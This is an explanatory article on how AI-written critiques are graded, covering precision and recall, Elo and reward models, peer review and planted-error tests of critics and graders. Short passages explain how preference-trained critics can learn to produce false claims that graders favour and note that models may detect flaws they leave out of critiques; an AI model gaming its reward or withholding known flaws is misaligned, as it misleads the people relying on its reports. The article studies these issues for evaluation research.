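# Grading AI critiques: does rater preference track accuracy?

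## What AI critiques are and how they are graded

A critique is a text that points out faults in a piece of work, such as a computer program, an argument or a scientific paper. The critic is the person or AI model that writes it, and the grader is the person or AI model that judges how good it is. AI developers now train large language models as critics. They often grade the results by showing people or other models several critiques of the same work and asking which is best. These rankings are quick to collect, but it is less clear whether they favour accurate critiques or ones that are longer, more confident or contain more small complaints. Researchers have had similar doubts for decades about peer review, in which scientists judge each other's papers before publication.

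### What a critic takes in and puts out

An AI critic takes in a task and somebody's attempt at it. It puts out written comments, often with a quotation of the passage that each one concerns. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) contains a short example. The task was to write a Python function that opens a file only if the file lies inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer amounted to this:

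```python
import os

def get_file_object(path):
    safe_dir = os.path.abspath("/safedir")
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full_path.startswith(safe_dir):
        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full_path)
```

The critic quoted the line with `startswith` and warned that a user could get round the check with a similarly named folder or a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location). Both warnings are right. The path `/safedir_private/keys.txt` begins with the characters `/safedir`, so the check lets it through. The critic's first proposed fix, the function `os.path.commonpath`, blocks the similarly named folder but not the symbolic link, because it compares the text of the paths and does not follow links. A grader therefore needs some knowledge of Python to tell how good the critique is, even though the code is only eight lines long.

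An item is one criticism within a critique, aimed at one aspect of the work. Suppose that a second critic returned three items on the same code: similarly named folders slip through, the function's name is vague, and `os.path.abspath` fails on relative paths. The first item is correct and serious. The complaint about the name is a nitpick, meaning an item that is true but too minor to matter. The remark about relative paths is a false claim, an item that reports a problem the work does not have, since converting relative paths is exactly what `abspath` does. (Some papers call this a hallucinated problem.)

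Precision is the share of a critique's items that are correct, here two out of three. Recall is the share of the work's real faults that the critique finds. If only the two security holes count as real faults, recall here is one out of two. Nitpicks inflate precision. Five more true but trivial remarks would raise it to seven out of eight, while recall would stay at one out of two.

To compute recall, a grader needs a full list of the real faults, and for most work nobody has one. One way around this is to plant errors in the work and check whether a critique finds them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used planted errors to train and test CriticGPT, the critic in the example above.

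### Where critics are at work in 2026

The largest use of AI critiques is probably code review. Programmers propose changes to shared code in "pull requests", and a colleague normally reads each change before it goes in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe* in October that AI agents start 40% of pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the volume of AI-written code quickly outgrows what people can check thoroughly, and propose automated review as one safeguard.

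By March 2026, GitHub's own critic accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site, and more than 12,000 organizations ran it on every pull request, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. It averages about 5.1 comments per review and makes no comments in 29% of reviews. GitHub judges it using internal tests on known code issues, developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and whether developers resolve the flagged issues before merging. OpenAI also runs a model over all of its internal pull requests, and Trębacz (2025), in a talk on that system, reported that more than 80% of developer reactions were positive. A thumbs-up is a weak grade because a developer can give one without checking the comment or seeing what another critic would have written.

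Scientific conferences have begun to use AI critics too. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which the AAAI conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports on an experiment at the machine learning conference ICML that assigned reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy allowing limited help from them. Of the surveyed reviewers under the ban, 22.5% said they had used a model anyway. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7% longer, but paper scores and final decisions hardly differed.

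Critics also help people judge other models' answers. Developers train chatbots partly on human comparisons of answers, and as OpenAI points out, chatbots make subtler mistakes as they improve, so people find the mistakes harder to spot. A critic can point people to a suspicious passage and explain what may be wrong with it.

### The origin of the method

The current line of research started with this last use. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained language models to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize such summaries. The models learned by imitating critiques that people had written. People also marked whether model-written critiques were valid and helpful, and the models learned to predict those marks. The paper's figures are now dated because they describe models far weaker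 than today's.

In the main experiment, paid labelers searched summaries for flaws, either unaided or with up to eight model-written critiques. With the critiques, they reported about 50% more flaws. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but the number of major and critical ones also rose.

That result alone could have meant that the labelers were accepting bad suggestions. To check, the researchers used summaries that people had written to be misleading, each with a hidden flaw its writer had recorded. Labelers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the criticisms valid with help and 73% without, so labelers found more of the flaws with almost no loss of precision.

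Grading was easier here than in many later uses because the labelers came from the same pool of people who had written the training critiques, and they could check any claim about a summary against the passage. The paper also reports that critiques can leave out flaws the model detects. The models could often tell that an answer was flawed without being able to describe the flaw, and the researchers saw no clear sign of that gap closing as models grew.

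### From preferences to a score

Graders can give each critique a yes-or-no mark, but preference comparisons are more common. In a preference comparison, a grader ranks two or more critiques of the same work, usually without knowing who wrote which. Ranking four critiques produces six pairwise comparisons.

The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of preference comparisons that a critic wins, counting each tie as half a win. If critic A is compared with critic B 100 times and wins 58, ties 12 and loses 30, its win rate is (58 + 6) / 100, or 64%.

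With many critics a table of win rates becomes hard to read, and some pairs may never have met. Researchers therefore fit a pairwise model, which gives each critic one number and predicts every matchup from the difference between two numbers. The best known is the Elo system, which came from chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the ratings of the two critics. Suppose A has 1,100 points and B has 1,000. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. The predicted win rate for A is 1/1.56, or 64%, the same as in the example above. A 200-point lead gives a predicted win rate of 76%. In practice, a program works backwards from the recorded wins and losses to find the ratings that make those results most probable.

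The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating changes nothing. A high rating on a leaderboard is therefore no evidence that a critic is usually right, since even the top critic may be wrong most of the time. The model also puts all critics on a single scale. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, it must predict that A beats C 76% of the time. But graders might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for brevity and C to A for tone, and no set of ratings can reproduce that cycle.

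### Reward models

The same comparisons can serve to train a critic. The usual route goes through a reward model, which is a model trained to predict graders' preferences and then used to train another model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. Engineers take a language model and alter it so that it outputs a single number, the reward, for any text. They then feed it pairs of texts, one that the grader chose and one that the grader rejected. With r_c and r_r for the two rewards, the predicted chance that the grader picks the chosen text is

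P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_c − r_r))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Elo uses the same formula in different units, with 400 Elo points equal to about 2.3 units of reward. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, which is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the chosen text's reward is 2 higher, and 2.13 when it is 2 lower. Each round of training therefore raises the rewards of chosen texts and lowers those of rejected ones.

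Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this reward model to train a language model. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect preferences and train the reward model on them. The language model generates many new texts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring texts more likely. Researchers had tried RLHF on control problems and text summarization before ChatGPT made it widely known. It works in much the same way for critics as for chatbots.

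The training penalty does not depend on whether a critique is true. If graders prefer a critique that contains a false claim, the reward model learns to score such critiques highly, and the critic then learns to write them. Lambert describes reward models as proxy objectives, or stand-ins for what the developer wants.

### Why preference may miss accuracy

Graders consult a critic because they cannot easily find all the faults themselves. They usually cannot check every claim in a critique either, so they have to judge it partly by what is easy to see, such as how long it is, how sure it sounds and whether it cites line numbers. McAleese and colleagues say they planted errors partly because style affects preference rates and obscure claims are hard for graders to check.

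The case for preference comparisons rests on Saunders and colleagues' stated assumption that checking a criticism is easier than finding the fault. The assumption plainly holds for the file-opening function, since anybody can run the code on `/safedir_private/keys.txt` and watch the check fail. It holds much less well for the complaint that a medical trial had the wrong control group, or that a proof fails in a case its author overlooked, because testing such a complaint can take an expert hours. How far preference follows accuracy should therefore depend on how hard the claims are to check and how much time the graders get.

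In measurement theory, reliability is how far repeated or independent grades of the same critique agree, and validity is how far a grade measures what it is meant to measure. Ten graders who always pick the longer critique agree perfectly, so their grades are reliable, but those grades are a poor measure of accuracy. Meta-evaluation tests whether a way of grading critiques is valid, and it needs some evidence about the critiques that does not come from the preferences being tested.

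### How peer review works

Journals have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI developers. An editor first decides whether a submitted manuscript merits a full review, and rejects many at this stage. The editor sends the others to reviewers, typically one to three researchers from the same field, who usually remain anonymous. Each reviewer writes a report on the paper's weaknesses, often with suggestions and a recommendation to accept, revise or reject. The editor weighs the reports, can overrule them, and sends the author the decision and most of the comments. If invited to revise, the author then responds to the criticisms.

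Large computer science conferences add a layer between reviewers and decision-makers. A meta-reviewer, also called an area chair, reads the reviews, the author's reply and the discussion, then writes a short meta-review with a summary and their own judgment. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) gives a typical load of 10 to 20 manuscripts per meta-reviewer. A few program chairs receive all the recommendations. The 2026 timetable of the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) gave reviewers four weeks and authors five days to reply, followed by two more weeks of discussion before the final meta-reviews.

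In the terms used for AI critiques, a peer reviewer is a critic, and an editor or meta-reviewer is a grader. Some conferences make this grading an explicit duty. At NeurIPS 2021, area chairs had to evaluate the quality of the reviews as well as recommend decisions on the papers, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). Editors depend on reviewers because no one person has the time and expertise to check every submission, and a chatbot's raters depend on a critic for much the same reason. To assess reviews, researchers have asked editors and authors to rate them, sent out manuscripts with planted errors, and compared reviewers' judgments with what later became of the papers. Each of these methods can also be used on AI critics.

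The findings on peer review apply less directly to AI critiques. A review includes a verdict on the whole paper, which a critique of a few lines of code does not need, and raters may be responding to that verdict. Human reviewers also write only a handful of reports a year and seldom learn how their reports were rated, whereas an AI critic can produce thousands of critiques a day and its developers can train it on the grades.

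## Checking each criticism for correctness, importance and evidence

In a preference comparison, graders judge each critique as a whole. They can instead judge each criticism separately and combine the judgments into a score. This takes longer, but it shows whether a critic lost because it made false claims, raised trivial points or missed serious faults. The ranking still depends on how much weight graders give each of these failings, so they need to set the weights before they start.

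### Why the criteria come first

Suppose a program has one serious bug and two trivial flaws. Critique A reports the serious bug and makes one false claim, while Critique B reports only the two trivial flaws. B has a higher precision than A (1 versus 0.5), even though it misses the serious bug.

To rank them, give 10 points for a serious find and 1 point for a nitpick, and subtract c points for a false claim:

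score of A = 10 − c

score of B = 1 + 1 = 2

A wins if c is below 8, B wins if c is above 8, and they tie at 8. The right value of c depends on what happens to the false claim. A programmer who can dismiss it in a minute loses little, so c might be 1. If an AI agent acts on every comment automatically, a false claim could break working code, and c could well exceed 8. The ranking also depends on the other values. With 3 points for a nitpick, it flips at c = 4. A grader who chooses these numbers after reading the critiques can make either one win, perhaps without noticing.

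Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) report a real case of such a flip in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. They tested five models, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, as code reviewers on 150 code changes. Haiku found more of the real problems (recall 0.293 against 0.248), but a larger share of Sonnet's reports were correct (precision 0.558 against 0.486). Haiku led by 0.365 to 0.343 on F1, which combines precision and recall, and the paper recommends smaller models partly on that basis. But when the researchers weighted critical problems at 4, high-severity ones at 2, medium ones at 1 and low ones at 0.5, Sonnet led by 0.543 to 0.485. The study shows that the choice of weights can change which model ranks higher, but it is weak evidence about the two models themselves. One author works for a company that sells code review, and some of the figures conflict. For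 example, the pooled findings of two models have lower recall than one of those models alone, which is impossible.

Some benchmarks publish their weights. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a test of AI code review, adds 0.40 times recall to 0.25 times precision, then subtracts 0.25 times the share of fabricated comments. Smaller terms cover factors such as repetition. Readers who think false claims should count more heavily can raise that penalty and recompute the ranking.

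Fixing criteria in advance is hard because people often discover what they care about while grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners use a tool for writing tests of AI outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their criteria, and some went back to change earlier grades. The researchers called this "criteria drift". *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports the same pattern and suggests that liking or disliking an output may change what an expert thinks the criteria should be. When raters compare critics, a preference for one critic's style could therefore become a criterion that favours that critic.

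A pilot round deals with much of the problem. Graders rate a small sample of critiques, revise their criteria as often as they like, and then write down the final criteria and weights. They leave the pilot critiques out of the real comparison.

### Precision, recall and F1

An early scheme for grading critiques piece by piece came from Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, break each critique into the smallest statements that make sense alone. These are often smaller than items, since one criticism may contain several statements. They computed precision over these statements. In place of a list of real faults, GPT-4 wrote a reference critique, and recall was the share of its statements that the critique under test made or implied. F1 combines precision and recall:

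F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A critique with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 scores only 0.18, so a critic cannot score well by making one safe remark.

The formula also contains a hidden choice about the cost of false claims. Let T be the number of correct finds, F the number of false claims and M the number of missed faults. If each correct item matches exactly one real fault, F1 simplifies to

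F1 = 2T / (2T + F + M)

One more false claim therefore lowers the score as much as one more missed fault. Critique A has T = 1, F = 1 and M = 2, so it scores 0.4. Critique B has T = 2, F = 0 and M = 1, so it scores 0.8. B scores higher because the formula gives the serious bug no more weight than a nitpick.

Weighting the faults by severity reverses the ranking. If the serious bug has a weight of 10 and each trivial flaw a weight of 1, A's recall is 10/12 and B's is 2/12. With precision unchanged, A's F1 rises to 0.63 and B's falls to 0.29. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a study of AI reviews of 20 computer architecture papers, reports a similar severity-weighted recall alongside ordinary recall.

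Sun and colleagues counted every statement equally, which probably lowered the human critics' scores. Human-written critiques had the highest precision, 83%, but a recall of 61% and an F1 of 64. Auto-J, a small open model, had a precision of 76%, a recall of 71% and the highest F1, 71. In the test set, human critiques contained 3.3 statements on average, compared with 8.1 for model-written critiques and 7.0 for the references. A critic who names only the decisive error will miss most of a seven-statement list, even if the other six statements hardly matter. Newer models have replaced those in the study, but counting statements equally will still cause this problem.

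Recall also depends on the quality of the list of faults used to measure it. A critique earned no recall for a real fault that GPT-4 had overlooked. Other researchers use human reviews as the list, which has a similar drawback. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* counts an AI comment as a false alarm if no human reviewer made a matching one. Yet when Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had scientists check AI criticisms that no human reviewer had raised, in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 82% were correct. Precision measured against human reviews therefore partly measures agreement with those reviewers.

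Graders can also report separate scores instead of combining them. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested code reviewers on changes that each contained a known defect. It reports how often a reviewer finds the defect and, separately, what share of its comments a programmer could act on. Even the strongest systems found only about a third of the known defects. Separate scores let readers apply their own weights, but they produce no overall winner when one reviewer finds more defects and another makes a larger share of useful comments.

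### Grading arguments when no answer key exists

No agreed method settles questions about free will or the best voting system, so nobody can write a full list of the real faults in an argument about them. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that people who disagree about a conclusion can still often agree on whether a particular objection to it is any good. They collected 951 critiques, about half of them written by models, of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the critiques and five other people rated some, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters usually spent 5 to 15 minutes on a short text and its critique.

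| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the criticism |

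Raters also record whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and give an overall score.

One text in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral "ought" from plain facts. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", and another makes the same objection to the second premise.

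Both critiques are short, clear and confident, so somebody going by tone and presentation would have little reason to prefer one to the other. Both also attack a central part of the argument, so every rater gave both a centrality of 1. But one critique attacks the first premise, which only reports what somebody believes, an ordinary fact. Three raters gave that critique strengths of 0, 0 and 0.1. The other attacks the second premise, which is where the "ought" comes in, because Aunt Dahlia's belief about Bertie can only be true if he really ought to marry Madeline. The same three raters gave that critique a strength of 1.

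Cooper and colleagues multiply strength by centrality because raters often cannot tell which claim a critique attacks. Suppose a critique shows that approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, fails some test, and claims that the test is extremely important when it matters little. One rater may think the critique attacks the claim that approval voting passes every important test. That claim is central, but the critique barely damages it, so the rater might give a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.1. Another rater may think the target is the narrower claim that approval voting passes this one test. The critique refutes that claim completely, but little depends on it, so this rater might give a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 1, which yields the same product.

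The product of strength and centrality is 0.1 either way. It estimates how far the critique refutes the whole position, so a product of 0.25 means that a reader who had been fully convinced should lower their confidence by a quarter. The raters found the split between the two scores so ambiguous that they did not try to settle disagreements about either one alone.

Several rules in the rubric address features that might sway a grader. A critique is equally strong whether it calls a claim wrong or only doubtful, as long as the reasons are the same. Appeals to authority add no strength on philosophical questions. A remark that the author fails to justify their claims, without specifying which ones, should generally score zero.

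Adding a false claim to a good critique normally lowers its correctness without changing its strength. A critique of nitpicks can be perfectly correct but have a product near zero. Critique A from the earlier example would therefore have a high product and middling correctness, while B would have a low product and perfect correctness. The penalty for false claims enters only through the overall score, which raters set by adjusting the product for errors, clarity, insight and padding. According to the rubric, a perfect refutation in a muddled critique full of errors might be worth only 0.5.

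The rubric leaves much to judgment. Four raters gave one critique about whether poverty makes people less free overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78, and they still disagreed after discussing it. Cooper and colleagues traced most of the lasting disagreements to different readings of the texts, and found it particularly hard to assign precise strengths between about 0.2 and 0.8.

### Three questions in order

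Scientific papers fall between computer programs and philosophical arguments. An expert can settle many criticisms by looking at the paper, but nobody has a complete list of its faults. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists to judge 2,960 items from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The work took 469 hours, or a little under ten minutes per item. The scientists asked up to three questions about each item:

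1. **Correctness.** Is the main point correct and clearly stated? If the scientist had even a slight doubt, the item failed and its rating ended there.
2. **Significance.** Does the point matter? "Significant" items would help improve the paper. "Marginally significant" ones, such as notes on typos, could stay in the review, and "not significant" ones would be better removed.
3. **Evidence.** Does the review support the point with enough evidence or reasoning? Scientists answered this only for items that were correct and at least marginally significant.

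Checking correctness first keeps a false claim from getting credit for sounding important or quoting many sources. The researchers call an item "fully positive" if it is correct and has the top level of significance and enough evidence.

An item could fail the first question because it was unclear, so a correctness rate of 86% does not mean that 14% of the items were false claims. The fully positive rate gives a nitpick no more credit than a false claim, so critique A would score 50% and critique B 0%. The rate also does not count missed faults, so a critic that made one excellent point and ignored ten others would score 100%.

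### How AI and human reviews scored

The journals had published the official peer reviews of all 82 papers, and an early version of each manuscript was still available. The researchers used the first-round reviews from up to three human reviewers per paper. For the AI reviews, they ran GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same early manuscripts. The models could open supplementary files and computer code and search the web, but the researchers blocked the publishers' sites.

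Each scientist assessed reviews of papers in their own subfield. After rating all the items for a paper, they named the best and worst human reviewers overall and marked which AI reviews matched or exceeded each of those two. The table below gives averages across papers, with the verdicts on whole reviews in the last two columns.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive | Matched or beat top human | Matched or beat lowest human |
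|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% | – | – |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% | 48.6% | 73.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% | 32.1% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% | 30.3% | 59.6% |

The AI reviewers were correct less often than the top-rated human, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Their correct criticisms were more important on average, and GPT-5.2 and Claude also gave better evidence. GPT-5.2 had a statistically significantly higher fully positive rate than the top-rated human. Claude and Gemini did not differ significantly from the top-rated human on this rate, and all three models beat the lowest-rated human.

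GPT-5.2 gained its lead on significance, which more than offset its lower rate of correct items. Scientists gave 442 ratings to its items and marked 384 (87%) as correct. Of those 384, 260 (68%) had the top level of significance. The top-rated humans' items received 1,139 ratings, of which 1,066 (94%) were correct, but only 570 of the correct ones (53%) reached the top level.

The AI reviewers' prompt probably contributed to this. It told them to write at most five items, raise only major issues and leave out anything uncertain. They averaged 4.2 items per review. Human reviewers had no such limit and averaged 8.8, including comments on typos and other small points that lowered their average significance. Kim and colleagues describe the cap as a stricter bar for the AI reviewers, but it also let them leave out their weaker criticisms.

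Counting the good items gives a different result from averaging over all items. The top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings, against 259 for GPT-5.2 (both totals count an item twice if two scientists rated it). Authors therefore got about twice as many first-rate criticisms from the best human reviewer, along with many weaker ones. Whether that makes the human review better depends on how much an author minds reading the weaker criticisms.

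The three models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. At least one of these, GPT-5.4, seems not to need a tight cap on the number of items. In the researchers' automated follow-up test, it wrote twice as many items when allowed fifteen, with no loss of precision. The percentages in the table are best read as results for those three models under those instructions.

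### Recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews

The scientists could also leave comments, and the researchers sorted 260 complaints about the AI reviews into 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common was ignorance of what a field accepts as normal (54 comments), followed by harsh or unrealistic demands (46), claims that something was missing when the paper contained it (37), overlap between the three AI reviews (28), vague or long-winded criticism (24), nitpicks (16) and confusion over technical terms (13).

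The other nine weaknesses were rarer. The models sometimes cited evidence from after the manuscript's date (9 comments), made too much of small mismatches between code and text (9), repeated limitations the authors had admitted (6) or misread a figure (6). Five comments concerned inaccurate or invented quotations. The last four categories, with seven comments in total, were overlooked supplements, ignorance of the authors' earlier work, a misread table and a failure to analyse figures.

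Two examples show why a grader may need different knowledge to judge correctness and significance. Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in its climate models. The scientist replied that the paper describes the correction, and gave the line numbers. Any careful reader of the paper could have caught that mistake.

In the other case, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because the physics laboratory CERN keeps them internally and the field does not expect authors to release them. A grader from another field would probably have marked it as a serious and well-supported criticism. Even among specialists, pairs of scientists who rated the same items agreed on significance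 60% of the time, compared with 86% for correctness.

Another difficulty is that a grader sometimes has to open a paper's code to tell a real criticism from a confidently invented one. One criticism that a scientist praised concerned a paper describing a wireless health monitor that took up to 800 measurements per second. Gemini 3.0 Pro found a half-second pause in the main loop of the accompanying code, which would limit the device to about two measurements per second. The scientist wrote that a human reviewer would not have looked there, and that the paper's core data would be wrong if the code was right.

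### Whether the scientists preferred the more accurate reviews

Among the human reviews, expert preference appeared to follow accuracy. In a paper-by-paper comparison, the top-rated human's items were correct 13.2 percentage points more often than the lowest-rated human's. The differences in significance and evidence were small enough that they could have been due to chance. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the individual ratings, the top-rated humans did better on all three questions, again with the widest gap on correctness.

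But the conditions were unusually favourable for preference to track accuracy. The scientists knew the subject and had just checked every item when they named the best and worst reviewer, unlike a rater who skims two critiques and picks one. The link may also be partly indirect. Since unclear items counted as incorrect, some of the preference may have been for clear writing. The top-rated humans also wrote more (1,139 ratings, against 833 for the lowest-rated humans), so a preference for longer reviews could have contributed.

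The verdicts on AI reviews fit the item ratings less well. Both methods rank the three models in the same order, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the whole-review verdicts closely track the item results. But GPT-5.2 had a clearly higher fully positive rate than the top-rated human, while scientists judged its review at least as good as that human's in only 48.6% of cases. Claude and Gemini were level with the top-rated human on that rate, but scientists judged their reviews at least as good less than a third of the time. These figures count ties as full successes, so counting ties as half would lower them.

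One possible reason is that the scientists gave incorrect items more weight than the fully positive rate does. They may also have valued the larger number of good points in the human reviews. The comparison was also demanding, since each scientist had just chosen the top-rated human as the best of up to three. The scientists knew which reviews came from AI, because the survey labelled them and the AI items had a fixed layout.

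Accuracy alone cannot explain the scientists' judgments. The AI reviewers were not clearly more correct than the lowest-rated human, yet scientists judged them at least as good in 60 to 73% of cases. Separating the possible reasons would require another experiment, in which scientists compared AI and human reviews of the same length and layout without knowing who wrote them.

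## Testing critics and graders with planted errors

When nobody has a full list of a work's faults, researchers can plant errors in it to create a partial list. They can test critics by counting how many planted errors each one finds, and test graders by checking whether they prefer the critiques that identify those errors.

### How to run the test

McAleese and colleagues illustrate the method with a short Python function that makes a list of n empty lists:

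```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

A programmer changes the last line to `return [[]] * n`. The new version looks tidier, and its output looks the same when printed. But the output contains one list repeated n times instead of n separate lists, so a user who adds a name to the first list will find it in all of them.

A full test has five steps:

1. Choose a work, ideally one with few faults of its own.
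2. Change it to create a fault, and write down what the fault is and why it matters.
3. Check that the fault is real.
4. Give the altered work to each critic without revealing the fault.
5. Mark each critique against the written description.

Researchers can easily get the third step wrong, since a change meant to spoil an experiment may turn out to be harmless. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can spot flawed machine learning experiments, uses human reviewers to check for this. They see the original and altered designs side by side, and choose the sounder one or answer "unclear". They then learn what the planted flaw was and judge it valid, ambiguous or invalid. If experts cannot pick the better design even when they see both, a critic that misses the flaw has not clearly failed.

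The fifth step needs a rule for what counts as finding the error. A critique that quotes `[[]] * n` and complains only that the notation is hard to read identifies the right line but misses the error. A sensible rule is that the critique must state either the cause (every entry is the same list) or the consequence (a change to one entry changes them all).

Some researchers now use software to plant the errors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a system that turns a paper into a knowledge graph, a network of its concepts and the links between them, then uses the graph to generate errors and sort them by severity. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) also uses models to insert errors into conference papers. Automation makes large tests easier to run, but models may tend to plant the kinds of error that other models find easily.

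### Using planted errors to test a grader

A researcher can test a grader with pairs of critiques that are identical except for one item. In a find pair, only one critique names the planted error. In a false-claim pair, both name it, but one also reports a problem that does not exist.

Suppose both critiques of the altered function start by saying that the name `n_lists` is vague. For a find pair, the researcher adds to one of them: "All n entries are the same list, so changing one changes them all." For a false-claim pair, both critiques contain that sentence, and one continues: "The function also crashes when n is 0." In fact, the function returns an empty list when n is 0. The grader sees the code and the two critiques, but not the description of the planted error, and picks the better critique. The researcher counts how often the grader picks correctly.

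The two critiques differ only by the extra sentence, so tone and layout cannot explain a grader's choice, though length still can. The table shows how four imaginary graders would do.

| Grader's habit | Correct on find pairs | Correct on false-claim pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer critique | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the shorter critique | 0% | 100% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
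| Checks every claim correctly | 100% | 100% |

If a researcher used only find pairs, a grader could get a perfect score by always picking the longer critique, without reading either one. The researcher can prevent this by using both kinds of pairs, or by filling the gap in the shorter critique with a harmless nitpick of the same length. With only 100 pairs, a score of 58 is weak evidence of skill, because a grader who flips a coin will get between 40 and 60 right in about 96% of tests.

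The false claims also need to vary in how hard they are to disprove. A grader could reject every claim that a quick run of the code disproves, such as the one about n = 0, and still accept most of those that take an hour to check.

*PaperAnchor* (2026) tested three Claude models as reviewers of 60 recent papers, using both original and edited versions. Five wrong numbers in a paper lowered its score by less than 3.5 points out of 100, even though the reviewers quoted those numbers in their reviews. When all the experiments and tables were missing, Opus took off about 6 points, Sonnet about 2.5 and the small model Haiku none. These models were grading papers, not critiques, but the result suggests a reason to ask graders about errors directly, since a grader can notice an error and still barely change the overall score.

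### What journal reviewers and editors noticed

Medical journals tested human reviewers with planted errors long before anyone tested AI that way. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious manuscript about a migraine drug, put 10 major and 13 minor errors into it, and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 people who returned a review found, on average, about 34% of the major errors and 23% of the minor ones. About two thirds did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

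Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger test with 607 *BMJ* reviewers, published in 2008 as *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* Each reviewer received up to three papers in succession, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers attended a workshop or worked through a training package between papers, but this had only small effects. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of these and similar trials, also puts human recall at between a quarter and a third and reports that training helped little.

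These figures understate how well the reviewers did their job, which was to advise an editor. A reviewer who sees that a trial did not assign its patients fairly may recommend rejection and stop there, since no rewriting can save the paper. In Baxt's test, 117 reviewers recommended rejection and only 15 recommended acceptance. Those who recommended rejection had found 39% of the major errors, compared with 17% for those who recommended acceptance. Most reviewers therefore reached the right verdict, even though they found fewer than half of the major errors on average.

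The same journal provides one of the few direct tests of whether graders give higher ratings to reviewers who find more faults. Its editors rated ordinary reviews from 1 to 5 as they came in. *Reliability of Editors' Subjective Quality Ratings of Peer Reviews of Manuscripts* (1998), by Michael Callaham and colleagues, compared reviewers' average ratings with the number of flaws they reported in a fictitious manuscript. Among 124 reviewers, the correlation was 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Highly rated reviewers reported about twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones.

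This is good evidence that editors' ratings contain some information about accuracy. Squaring the correlation gives 0.28, so differences in rating account for about 28% of the variation in flaws found. But the result concerns averages over several reviews, and a single rating is less dependable than an average. The result also doesn't rule out a role for length. Reviewers who usually list many complaints would tend to find more of the planted flaws, and editors might rate them highly just for looking thorough. To separate these explanations, the editors would have had to rate reviews of equal length or also count the reviewers' false claims.

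### CriticGPT

The best-known test of an AI critic with planted errors is the 2024 CriticGPT study. CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 that McAleese and colleagues trained to criticize code. Current models are far stronger, so its scores are out of date, but the study is still useful because it recorded both what the critics found and which critiques people preferred.

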